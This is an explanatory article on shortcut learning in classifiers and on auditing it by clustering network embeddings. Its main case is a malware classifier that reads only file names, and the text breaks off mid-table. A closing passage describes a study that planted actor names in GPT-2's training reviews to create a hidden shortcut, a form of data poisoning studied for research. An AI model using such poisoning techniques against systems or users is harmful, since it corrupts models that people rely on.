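# Detecting shortcuts in classifiers by clustering their internal representations of the training data

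## Shortcuts, embeddings and clusters

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia, or malicious and benign files. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, and developers judge them mainly by their accuracy on examples held back from training. But if the examples of one class happen to share an incidental mark, a network can score well by detecting the mark while learning little about the task. A cluster audit is one way to look for such marks. The auditor passes the training data through the trained network, records the network's internal description of each example, groups similar descriptions, and looks at what the members of each group have in common.

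### Training, testing and shortcuts

Training starts from labelled examples, each an input paired with its correct class. The network turns an input into one score per class through many multiplications and additions, whose coefficients (the weights) start out roughly random. A training program measures how far the scores are from the labels and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't specify which features of the input the network should use, so the network can come to rely on any feature that lowers the error.

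Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. They usually create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. This test exposes a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but any regularity that runs through the whole collection, including an accidental one, will be in both sets.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the task is about, and that may stop predicting the label in other data. Papers also call it a "spurious feature" or "artifact". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) instead use "shortcut" for the decision rule that relies on such a feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the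 moons were always in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons in the original pictures, so no test on pictures of that kind could have shown which of the three the network used.

Hospitals supply a more everyday example. Technicians who take a chest X-ray often place a small metal token at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network that they trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the test images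 from each of the two, and the token was among the things it had learned to detect. That matters because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, without a glance at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

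A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on test images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Indiana's images might simply be harder, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate of pneumonia was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue. Cropping out the token would probably not have helped much, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

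Other medical classifiers show similar patterns. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs that a medical image-and-text model with good test scores picks up on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it.

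Shortcuts differ in how well they predict the label. Knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia, but it doesn't determine the label, since about two thirds of the Mount Sinai images carried no pneumonia label. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, added a hospital tag to 50% of the X-rays of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic ones. A rule that called every tagged knee healthy and every untagged knee arthritic would be right for about 74% of those images. The accuracy of the network they trained averaged 76.5% across the four combinations of tag and diagnosis, but was only 37.3% on tagged arthritic knees.

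A degenerate shortcut is so simple, and so common in one class, that it is nearly enough to separate the classes. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, deliberately created one by pasting a 4-by-4-pixel white square into every training image, at a position that indicated the class. Networks of three different designs scored almost perfectly on test images with the square and much worse on test images without it. The word "degenerate" comes from Nguyen, Raff and Sant-Miller (2019), in *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?*, who trained a malware classifier on file names alone. When it did surprisingly well, they asked whether one class had a "degenerate naming convention" that made it trivial to distinguish from the other.

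### From a file name to an embedding

The network that Nguyen and colleagues used is small enough that we can follow a single name through it, such as ctvqzym.exe, one of the malicious names in their data. The network reads at most the first 100 characters of a name. Its first layer replaces each character with a list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the network's other parameters.

Six convolutional layers come next. Each slides 256 pattern detectors along the name and records how strongly each detector responds at each position. The detectors span seven positions in the first two layers and three in the other four. An early detector might respond to a fragment such as ".exe". Later detectors work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to broader patterns, such as a jumble of consonants followed by an extension. Three of the six layers also shorten the sequence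 by merging every three neighbouring positions into one. Two fully connected layers follow, each with 1,024 units that take input from every output of the previous layer. The final layer turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into two scores, one for benign and one for malicious.

An embedding is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for an input. For example, the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer before the scores, produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers for the file name ctvqzym.exe. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so each file name becomes a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the distance between any two names can be measured.

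Why should names that the network treats alike end up close together? Part of the answer is in the arithmetic of the final layer. If z is the embedding, the score for class c is

score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c)

where w(c) is a list of 1,024 weights, b(c) is a single number, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The final layer has no other information about the name. Two names with almost the same z must therefore get almost the same scores.

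However, two names can get the same scores even if their embeddings are far apart, because the final layer reduces 1,024 numbers to two. This helps an audit because malicious names can form many separate groups, one for each pattern the network has learned, instead of a single group.

Each unit in the penultimate layer responds to some combination of patterns in the name, so names with the same patterns activate the same units and get similar embeddings. Training adjusts those units to lower the error, and it need not preserve differences that don't help with this. If the network has come to rely on random-looking letters before ".exe", the embedding of ctvqzym.exe should be close to that of a made-up name like bhxwkrp.exe, with which it shares hardly any letters, and far from that of iexplore.exe. Kuhn and colleagues treat it as well known that networks give similar representations to images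 that are similar for the purposes of the task, and they add that images with a shortcut often cluster for this reason. The arithmetic guarantees only that close embeddings get close scores, so a shortcut may not form a cluster of its own.

### Grouping the embeddings

The auditor can't see points in 1,024 dimensions and so needs an algorithm to find the groups. The two most common in this area are k-means and HDBSCAN.

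k-means requires the user to fix the number of clusters, k, in advance. As scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the guide to a Python software library, explains, the algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. Every point ends up in some cluster, however poorly it fits. The outcome also depends on the starting centres, which is why users often run the algorithm several times. Kuhn and colleagues first compressed their embeddings to 50 dimensions and then set k to 2. They checked whether more clusters would work better and found no benefit, though they were working with datasets that each had one known shortcut.

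HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions into clusters and labels the rest as noise. The user sets the approximate minimum size of a cluster, but not the number of clusters. The algorithm links the points into a tree, using a distance that puts points in sparse regions further from all the others, then cuts the links starting with the longest. Pieces smaller than the minimum size become noise. Nguyen and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because its clusters are stable, it handles outliers, and it does not need the number of clusters in advance. This last property suits file names, because an auditor is unlikely to know how many naming habits a collection contains.

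UMAP draws a map of the data, usually in two dimensions, so that people can look at it. McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced it in *UMAP* (2018) as a general technique for reducing the number of dimensions. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight, and then arranges the points so that strongly linked ones stay together. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) notes that the user sets how many neighbours to count. Going from 1,024 dimensions to two always loses some information, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking the resulting picture as "absolute truth" about the data.

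### Scoring the clusters

An audit can produce far more clusters than anyone has time to read, so auditors also use summary scores. Homogeneity measures how far each cluster contains a single class. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, defined it as

homogeneity = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(class) is the uncertainty about the class of a random example, and H(class | cluster) is the average uncertainty that remains once you know the example's cluster. The entropy of the classes, in bits, is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples in class i.

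Suppose there are 10 malicious and 10 benign files. The classes are evenly split, so H(class) is 1 bit. A clustering algorithm puts 8 malicious files in cluster A, and the other 2 malicious files in cluster B with all 10 benign ones. Inside A there is no uncertainty left. Inside B the shares are 2/12 and 10/12, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Cluster B holds 12 of the 20 files, so

H(class | cluster) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39

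and homogeneity is 1 − 0.39/1 = 0.61. Put differently, knowing the cluster removes 61% of the uncertainty about the class. The score reaches 1 when every cluster contains one class only, and it is 0 when every cluster has the same mix as the whole collection. Rosenberg and Hirschberg divide by H(class) because the size of the raw entropy depends on how large the classes are.

An auditor cares about homogeneity because a shortcut is by definition much more common in one class, so a cluster that forms around it should be nearly pure. Unfortunately a cluster that forms around a genuine sign of malware should be nearly pure too. (So is a cluster with one member, which is one of several ways in which such scores can mislead.)

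The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are, without using the classes. A point's score is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. A point at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 5 from the nearest other cluster scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A point that is closer on average to the other cluster gets a negative score. The average over all points lies between −1 and 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated clusters.

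### The steps of a cluster audit

Put together, an audit runs as follows. Details vary from one research group to the next.

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Pass the training data through the trained network and save each example's penultimate-layer embedding. (Kuhn and colleagues do this with a held-out validation set and average the outputs of their network's last block.)
3. Cluster the embeddings with k-means, HDBSCAN or a similar algorithm, and perhaps draw a UMAP map to look at alongside.
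4. Score the clusters, to find the ones dominated by a single class and to see how distinct they are.
5. Read the members. Kuhn and colleagues start with the 20 images nearest each cluster's centre. The few members from the "wrong" class also deserve a look, because they may carry the mark without the label that usually goes with it.
6. State a suspected shortcut in terms specific enough to be wrong, such as "the network calls a file malicious when its name is a string of random letters".
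7. Test the suspicion by changing the mark, leaving the rest of the input alone, and checking whether the predictions change.

Step 6 is not enough, because a network can register a mark without basing its answers on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of an image network that focused on text in the corner of the picture instead of the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. They then switched that component off in a version of the network trained for diagnosis. Only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed about as often for X-rays where the component had focused on the corner (4.9%) as for the others (5.2%). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. But the results would be much the same if the network registered the text and did not use it for diagnosis. Altering the text in the images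 and comparing the diagnoses would distinguish between these explanations.

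## A case report: the malware classifier that read only file names

Nguyen and colleagues presented their file-name classifier at the IEEE Big Data conference in 2019. Investigators of a break-in sometimes recover a file's name but not its contents, and a newly connected drive can hold thousands of files that would take a long time to scan. In such cases, a guess from the name could help people decide what to examine first. The researchers did not intend the classifier to replace antivirus software.

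There were two reasons to expect names to help. Developers usually give software descriptive names. Criminals who spread malware widely can't name every copy by hand, so they probably generate the names with a program, which tends to leave patterns. But Nguyen and colleagues expected attackers to choose names more carefully in small, targeted attacks. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes names as insufficient on their own, but says they may be useful alongside other evidence or when the file itself is gone.

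### Where the names came from

The files came from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public dataset built from 1.1 million Windows programs. For legal and security reasons, Anderson and Roth released measurements of each program's contents and its hash, a fingerprint that identifies the file, but not the programs. The labels came from VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files uploaded by users with dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. This leaves out files that the products disagreed about, and Anderson and Roth called the dataset relatively "easy".

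The test files date from November and December 2017, and the training files are older. This makes the test somewhat stricter than a random split, because a naming habit that had disappeared by November would no longer help the classifier. But the names in both sets came from the same source, files that people uploaded to VirusTotal.

EMBER contains no file names. Nguyen and colleagues took them from VirusTotal's reports, which list the names under which users submitted each file. They used the first name if a file had several, and dropped files that had none. So a "file name" here is whatever the file was called when somebody uploaded it. The malware's author may have chosen the name, a program may have generated it when saving a temporary copy, or an analyst may have renamed the file before uploading it. Mertens (2025), in *What's My (File)Name?*, notes that people who start analysing a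 suspicious file usually call it something like "sample.exe", "malware.exe" or "suspicious.exe". When a file is uploaded under such a name, the classifier's input more or less contains the label.

In an initial analysis, Nguyen and colleagues found many files that were easy to classify in bulk because someone had added malware-related words to the original name. They then dropped every file whose name contained "vir", "mal" or "hack". The cluster audit did not find this shortcut, the clearest in the study, because the clustering came later and used the filtered data.

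The filter is crude and would remove innocent names such as "environment.dll" and "small.exe" while letting "suspicious.exe" and "trojan.exe" through. Nguyen and colleagues looked for other large-scale naming habits that might come from users uploading known malware, but found none.

They were left with 284,999 benign and 185,615 malicious training files, and 99,204 benign and 84,086 malicious test files. EMBER has 300,000 labelled training files of each class, so 95% of the benign files remained but only 62% of the malicious ones. In the test set, which covers the last two months of 2017, the shares were 99% and 84%. Malicious files were therefore removed far more often than benign ones, and removals were more common in the training period than in the test period. The counts don't show how many of the removed files had no name and how many the filter caught.

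This cleaning removed the obvious differences between the classes. Benign and malicious names had similar lengths and used nearly the same characters equally often. Some characters appeared in only one class (307 in malicious names, 621 in benign ones), but only about 0.1% of the names in either class contained any of them, so a classifier would have to find a less obvious difference.

### How well the names predicted the label

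The simplest classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up one weight for each feature it finds in the input. Its features were 3-grams, the three-character sequences in a name. For example, "a.exe" contains "a.e", ".ex" and "exe". The training names contained 163,177 different 3-grams. The other name-based classifier was the character-level network described earlier.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is high only if both are high. Recall is the share of a class's files that the classifier gets right. Precision is the share of the files it assigns to a class that really belong there.

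| Classifier | What it reads | F1, benign | F1, malicious | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 3-grams | Name | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Character-level network | Name | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Decision trees released with EMBER | Contents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two-hidden-layer network | Contents | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two-hidden-layer network | Contents and name embedding | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

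Names alone get surprisingly close to the 0.99 of classifiers that examine the contents. Logistic regression also does notably well, given that it uses no information about order beyond three characters. In the logistic regression, the 3-grams that pointed most strongly to benign files include pieces of file extensions, such as ".so" and "pyd", while those for malicious files include "tdL", "kns" and "xtC". Nguyen and colleagues saw no obvious giveaways among these 3-grams, and report that "vir", "mal" and "hack" would have dominated the list if they had kept the names containing them.

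The last row of the table is odd because adding the name embedding to the contents made the classifier worse. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that names are a redundant and noisy version of information already in the file. Another possible reason is that the embeddings came from a network that had already trained on the same files. Names would then look more reliable while the combined classifier was training than they were on the test files.

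The F1 score of 0.95 also depends on the proportion of benign files in the test set, which was 54%. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that benign files outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1 in practice. The network's recall was 0.96 for benign files and 0.93 for malicious ones. If those rates held at 80 to 1, then among 100 malicious files and 8,000 benign ones, the network would flag 93 of the malicious files and about 320 of the benign ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged files would be malicious, compared with one in 81 files picked at random. The classifier could therefore be useful for deciding which files to examine first, but it would be poorly suited to blocking files automatically.

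### The audit

Nguyen and colleagues thought that readers might find these results suspicious and that test accuracy alone would not resolve their doubts. The same simple names might have recurred in both the training and the test data, or one class might have had a degenerate naming convention.

The researchers computed the penultimate-layer embeddings of all 470,614 training names and drew a UMAP plot of them, showing every 50th name. The plot had a couple of dense, well-separated groups of malicious names, and most names had neighbours of their own class.

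They then ran HDBSCAN on the embeddings. It found 9,051 clusters and labelled 32% of the names as noise, including 111,378 benign names (39% of all benign names) and 41,112 malicious ones (22% of all malicious names). Malicious names therefore fell into clusters more often, as one would expect if programs generated many of them.

The homogeneity of the clusters, excluding the noise, was 0.916. The paper mistakenly equates homogeneity with H(C|K), its notation for H(class | cluster), and gives 1 as the value for pure clusters, although H(C|K) would be 0 for them. The reported number must be the normalised score defined earlier, because an H(C|K) of 0.916 would mean that the clusters revealed almost nothing about the class, and the plots show many clusters that contain only one class.

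The clusters held 173,621 benign and 144,503 malicious names, so H(class) is 0.994 bits. A score of 0.916 leaves 8.4% of that uncertainty, or about 0.083 bits per name. If all clusters were equally impure, about 1% of names would be in a cluster where the other class was the majority. If the impurity were concentrated in a few evenly mixed clusters, the share would be about 4%. Either way the clusters are very pure, but this is less impressive than it sounds because training had already pushed the two classes apart in this layer.

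Nguyen and colleagues show three of the clusters in detail:

- One contains only malicious files. Their names imitate a backup program, with a random sequence of characters in front. This seems to be the habit of a single type of malware.
- One contains both classes. Its names range from short and readable, through long but still readable, to very long strings of random characters.
- One contains only benign files, with extremely long and random-looking names. Most end in ".bin" or in a pattern of dashes followed by a temporary-file name, such as 2-260890ee-19ff-4deb-924f-e1adcd4f74ff.dtm00008.temp.

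The network must be sensitive to more specific patterns than the presence of random characters, such as where those characters are and what follows them. If it treated random characters alone as a sign of malware, the files in the benign cluster should have landed among the malicious ones.

It's harder to say whether any of these patterns is a shortcut. If the malware itself creates the fake backup names, they will also be present on a victim's computer, and a name-based classifier is right to use them. The temporary names look like a particular program made them. If they are common in EMBER mainly because a few users of that program uploaded a lot of files, they would be a poor guide to whether a file is malware. Reading the names in a cluster can't settle the question, because they look the same whether or not the pattern is a shortcut. Even finding out which part of a name the network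 relies on would require editing names.

### Repeated names and the lookup classifier

Because so many clusters were pure, Nguyen and colleagues worried that some might consist of one repeated file name. For each cluster, they calculated the share of members that had its most common name. The shares were spread fairly evenly, from clusters with mostly one name to clusters with many, and had no clear relation to the cluster's size or how malicious it was. Some repetition is natural, since different versions of a program share a name and malware often uses the names of well-known applications.

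However, this check only counts exact copies. If every file in the fake-backup cluster has a different random prefix, the check would count all the names as distinct, even though they follow one template.

Because some clusters did consist mostly of copies, Nguyen and colleagues built a lookup classifier that searches the training data for exactly the same name as the test file. It returns the label of the matching name, or "unseen" if there is no match. Its recall was 0.52 for benign files and 0.23 for malicious ones, compared with 0.96 and 0.93 for the network. When it found a match, its label was usually right, with a precision of 0.90 for benign and 0.98 for malicious.

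So about half of the benign test files could be classified with no learning at all beyond a list of names. That is a lot, and the overall F1 score hides it. But the same figures also show that the network did more than memorise. Suppose that it got every file right that the lookup got right, which is the assumption least favourable to it. To reach its overall recall, it must then have been right on the following share of the remaining files:

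(network recall − lookup recall) / (1 − lookup recall)

If the network correctly classified every file that the lookup did, it also correctly classified (0.96 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 92%, of the remaining benign files and (0.93 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or about 91%, of the remaining malicious files. If it missed some of the files that the lookup got right, its accuracy on the rest must have been even higher.

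These remaining files include not only files with unseen names but also those whose names the lookup found but mislabelled. The precision figures give a rough count of the mislabelled malicious files. The lookup labelled about 57,300 test files benign, and 10% of them, or about 5,700, were malicious files whose names the training data listed as benign. Even if the network classified all of these correctly, it must still have recognised about 90% of the malicious files with new names. The figure for benign files with new names stays at about 92%.

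The 5,700 files are also naturally occurring counterexamples that expose a limit of reading only file names. A classifier that does so must give the same answer for the real iexplore.exe and for malware with the same name, and no amount of training can change that.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy on unseen names separately, so we have only this lower bound. The actual figure would have been more useful, especially next to the accuracy on names the network had seen. A large gap between the two would have meant that repetition was inflating the headline score, and a small one would have largely ruled that out.

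Even a good score on unseen names could come from near-copies of training names. Suppose the training data contained qzkx_backup.exe and the test data contained wvtr_backup.exe (both made up). The lookup would label the second name "unseen", but the network would only need to have memorised the ending they share. A stricter test would keep whole clusters out of training, so that no test name shares a template with a training name. This test would probably understate the classifier's practical usefulness, because real malware reuses templates, but it would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising particular templates.

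### Was there really no systemic issue?

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that there was "no obvious systemic issue leading to inflated accuracy scores". The evidence is fairly good that no single naming habit explains the accuracy. The clustered names fall into 9,051 groups averaging 35 members, and both classes contain several kinds of name. Some of these groups may be fragments of the same habit, since HDBSCAN can split names that differ in length or extension. But one habit seems unlikely to produce fake backup program names, random strings and temporary file names.

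The evidence is much weaker on whether the way people upload files to VirusTotal inflated the accuracy. Thousands of small habits could together inflate it just as well as one big habit could. One user might upload a folder of malware with numbered names, while another might use a tool that adds a date to each name. Each habit would form its own small, pure cluster, and no single cluster would look systemic. Nguyen and colleagues inspected "a number of the clusters" by hand, and the summary scores they calculated for the rest don't depend on where a name came from. They also don't describe the names that HDBSCAN labelled as noise, which were almost a third of the data.

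The paper also does not report running the same audit on the unfiltered data, where names containing "vir", "mal" and "hack" were a known shortcut. This would have been a good test of the method. If those names had formed obvious clusters, the lack of similar clusters in the filtered data would be more reassuring. If they had been scattered over hundreds of clusters, readers would know that the audit can miss a leak of this size.

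*Learning from Context* (Kyadige, Rudd and Berlin, 2019), a study from the same year, shows what such a leak can look like. The researchers, who worked at the security company Sophos, trained one malware classifier on full file paths (the file name plus the folders that contain it), one on file contents and one on both. The paths came from the computers of a security company's customers, so they should be closer to real use than uploads to VirusTotal.

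They checked the combined classifier with LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of one input (here by deleting or replacing a random part of the path) and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores for them, which gives each part of the path a weight. In the malicious files they examined, the ten parts that raised the score most were all hashes, written as long strings of hexadecimal digits. Some customers had been testing the company's product by downloading folders of known malware in which each file was named after its own hash.

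Kyadige and colleagues removed 25,591 of the 275,374 files in the test set because their paths contained such strings, the company's name, or the words "malware" or "prevalent". The AUC of the path-only classifier fell only slightly, from 0.975 to 0.968. But the effect was large at the very low false-alarm rates that antivirus products need. With one false alarm per 1,000 benign files, the classifier's detection rate fell from 61% to 52%, and with one per 10,000 it fell from 37% to 23%. They pruned only the test set, so the classifier had still learned from the hash names.

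A filter for "vir", "mal" and "hack" would not remove hashes. One of the five benign names that Nguyen and colleagues print as examples is e5b355a6c7cb37ba88f6a6daa61fce5f, which has 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of a common type of hash, so some names of this kind remained in their data. They do not report how these names split between the classes, although a simple text search could have counted them. Hashes did no harm if the split was close to even, but they were another shortcut if it was lopsided, as it seems to have been in the Sophos study.

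File names can still help a classifier detect malware. Kyadige and colleagues also found a family of malware that always installed itself as app.exe, in a temporary folder with a random nine-digit name. Of the 969 such files in the test set, the contents-only classifier caught 152, and adding the path caught another 575. Attackers could change this habit at any time. The combined classifier also made some new mistakes, such as clearing malicious files because their paths contained words like "payroll" that were mostly associated with benign files.

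### Artifacts in classifiers that read the contents

Classifiers that read the file itself can have the same problem, and Anderson and Roth describe an early example. The Adobe Malware Classifier used seven measurements of a program's structure, and its developers trained it on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 benign ones. Most of the benign files came from Windows, and critics suggested that the classifier had mainly learned to tell Windows files from other files. When Anderson and Roth ran it on the EMBER test set, it raised an extremely large number of false alarms and detected little malware.

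*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) examined two networks that were trained on EMBER and read a program's raw bytes. It estimated how much each byte contributed to the networks' scores for 210 malicious and 210 benign files. About half of the total contribution came from the program's code. "Slack" space, the unused bytes that a compiler leaves between sections, contributed 26% in one network and 41% in the other for benign files, but only 9% and 11% for malicious files. The sample is small, and all the benign files came from one folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so their slack may be more alike than that of benign software in general.

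*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) concentrated on packing. A packed program is compressed or encrypted, and unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors use packing to hide their code, but ordinary developers also use it to make programs smaller or harder to copy. If most of the malware in a dataset is packed and most of the benign software isn't, a classifier can do well by detecting packing.

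Mohammed and Zhang trained classifiers on sets of 8,792 programs, half of them packed malware and half benign. Over six experiments, they raised the share of benign programs that were packed from 0% to 100%. In each experiment, they trained the classifier five times on different samples. To see which features mattered most, they used a tool called TRUSTEE, which builds a small decision tree that imitates the classifier. Then they worked with security experts to find out what those features were.

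When none of the benign programs were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text "QQSV". These four letters are the bytes of four instructions that a Microsoft compiler often produces in a row. They occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs, but in fewer than 380 of the 4,396 malicious ones, where packing had scrambled the code. Once some of the benign programs were packed too, the top features became fragments of the digital certificates that software companies use to sign their products. In one run where two fifths of the benign programs were packed, the top fragment appeared in 63% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones. Certificate fragments remained at the top even when every program was packed. Mohammed and Zhang judged that less than 15% of the important features reflected malicious behaviour.

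The shift from compiler traces to certificates is the most useful result, because it suggests that removing one shortcut can lead a classifier to rely on another. However, a missing certificate is arguably fair evidence against a program, so not everyone would call it an artifact. The experiments also could not show whether the classifiers would classify unpacked malware as benign, because none of the six mixes contained any.

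Mohammed and Zhang also report that a second type of classifier, XGBoost, relied on the same kinds of feature. But for the mix without packed benign programs, the importance scores they list for XGBoost match those of the first classifier to three decimals in all five runs. Two different classifiers are unlikely to produce such a close match, so it may be a copying error. The scores for the other mixes differ between the two classifiers and support the claim better.

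Their results on EMBER are harder to interpret. In two of the three runs they list, the imitation tree gave all the importance to a single feature, a different one each time. Mohammed and Zhang take this to mean that the classifier relied heavily on one statistical cue. It could also mean that the tree imitated the classifier poorly, as the classifier was more than 95% accurate.

Newer data would allow a better version of the file-name study. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers took equal numbers of benign and malicious files each week and skipped near-duplicates from the same week, but they compared only the files' contents, so repeated names could remain. The metadata they describe includes hashes but not file names. However, looking up a file by its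 hash on VirusTotal returns all the names associated with it, according to the *Files* page of VirusTotal's technical documentation.

The collection also has 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. When these files replaced the ordinary malware in the test set, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) of Joyce and colleagues' contents-based classifier fell from 0.997 to 0.572. These files would be a good test for a classifier that reads only file names, since unrecognised malware is less likely to have been renamed "malware.exe" by the person who uploads it.

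## What test-set accuracy shows and what a cluster audit adds

The file-name classifier scored an F1 of 0.95 on names from the same source as its training names, so any naming habit common to that source could have raised the score. Suppose 95% of the malicious files in a collection have names that follow one pattern, and a developer sets aside 2,000 malicious files at random for testing. The share of those files that follow the pattern will nearly always be between 94% and 96%, so a model that relies on the pattern will do as well in the test as in training.

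### Two models for the same files

Consider two imaginary models, trained on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files and tested on files in the same proportions. Model A examines the contents and gets 95% of each class right. Model B answers "malicious" if the name follows the pattern and "benign" if it doesn't. The pattern occurs in 95% of malicious files and in no benign ones, so B's accuracy is

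(95% + 100%) / 2 = 97.5%

and B wins. Now suppose the attackers change the program that names their files. B calls every file benign and scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, while A still scores 95%. The pattern doesn't even have to disappear. If a share p of malicious files has it, B's accuracy is (1 + p)/2, so A overtakes B as soon as p falls below 90%.

The test result was still correct. As long as the names stay the same, B makes half as many mistakes as A, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants to sort more files from this collection. But the 97.5% accuracy is not evidence of how B would perform on files from elsewhere, or of whether it can recognise malware.

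A real network can use both the name and the contents, but it can fit most of the training data without learning to use the contents well. Of the 10,500 files without the pattern, 10,000 are benign, so calling all of them benign is right 95% of the time. A network that has learned nothing about what malware contains is penalised only on the other 500 files.

A popular collection of news articles closely resembles this example. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines this corpus of 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from other outlets. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels articles genuine if they mention Reuters and fake otherwise would therefore be about 99.6% accurate.

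Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicate articles, then trained a logistic regression on the remaining words. Its F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left a score of 0.926. Those words included "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", typical of web pages with pictures. The shortcut is a whole style of writing, so deleting a few words can't remove it.

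### What the clusters of the two models might contain

Suppose, for simplicity, that each imaginary model's embeddings form two clusters, one with the files it classifies as malicious and one with the rest. Suppose also that A's mistakes are unrelated to file names. The "malicious" clusters would then contain the following training files.

| Training files | Total | In A's "malicious" cluster | In B's "malicious" cluster |
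|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with the pattern | 9,500 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Malicious, without the pattern | 500 | 475 | 0 |
| Benign, without the pattern | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |

Homogeneity is 0.71 for A and 0.85 for B, so B scores higher on this measure as well as on accuracy. Checking only what a cluster's members share is also misleading, because it would lead an auditor to wrongly suspect A. About 90% of the files in A's malicious cluster have the pattern, but that is because most malware in the collection has it, and A doesn't use names at all.

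The 500 malicious files without the pattern are much more informative. A places 95% of them with the other malware, and B places all of them with the benign files. An auditor who has noticed the pattern should therefore check which clusters contain the malicious files that lack it.

Real clusters would be messier. A's malicious files would probably form several groups, perhaps one for programs that encrypt a victim's files and another for programs that steal passwords, each with a mixture of names. B can't tell those two kinds of program apart, so its clusters would mix them.

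This check needs exceptions, so it would not work on a collection in which every malicious file had the pattern. A large network can also memorise a small number of exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on small datasets. In some of these datasets, a shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images. The networks often classified even the exceptions in the training data perfectly, but on new images, accuracy on the worst-classified combination of class and shortcut was below 10% in several cases. Memorised exceptions may appear among their own class in the training embeddings and make the network look better than it is, so it would be safer to look up some held-out exceptions as well.

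### Planted actors in film reviews

In the two-model example, the shortcut raises the test score. A shortcut can also leave the score almost unchanged, as Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens found with film reviews in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24,862 short review excerpts to classify them as positive or negative. In a few of the positive training excerpts, they replaced the actor's name with that of one "good" actor, and in a few negative ones with that of one "bad" actor. They picked both actors arbitrarily, so "good" and "bad" don't describe their acting.

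The researchers then took about 10,000 test reviews and made three versions of each, one with the original actor, one with the good actor and one with the bad actor. They repeated the experiment with four pairs of actors. The results below are averages over the four pairs.

| Share of training reviews with each planted actor | Unaltered reviews | Negative reviews, original actor | Negative reviews, "good" actor |
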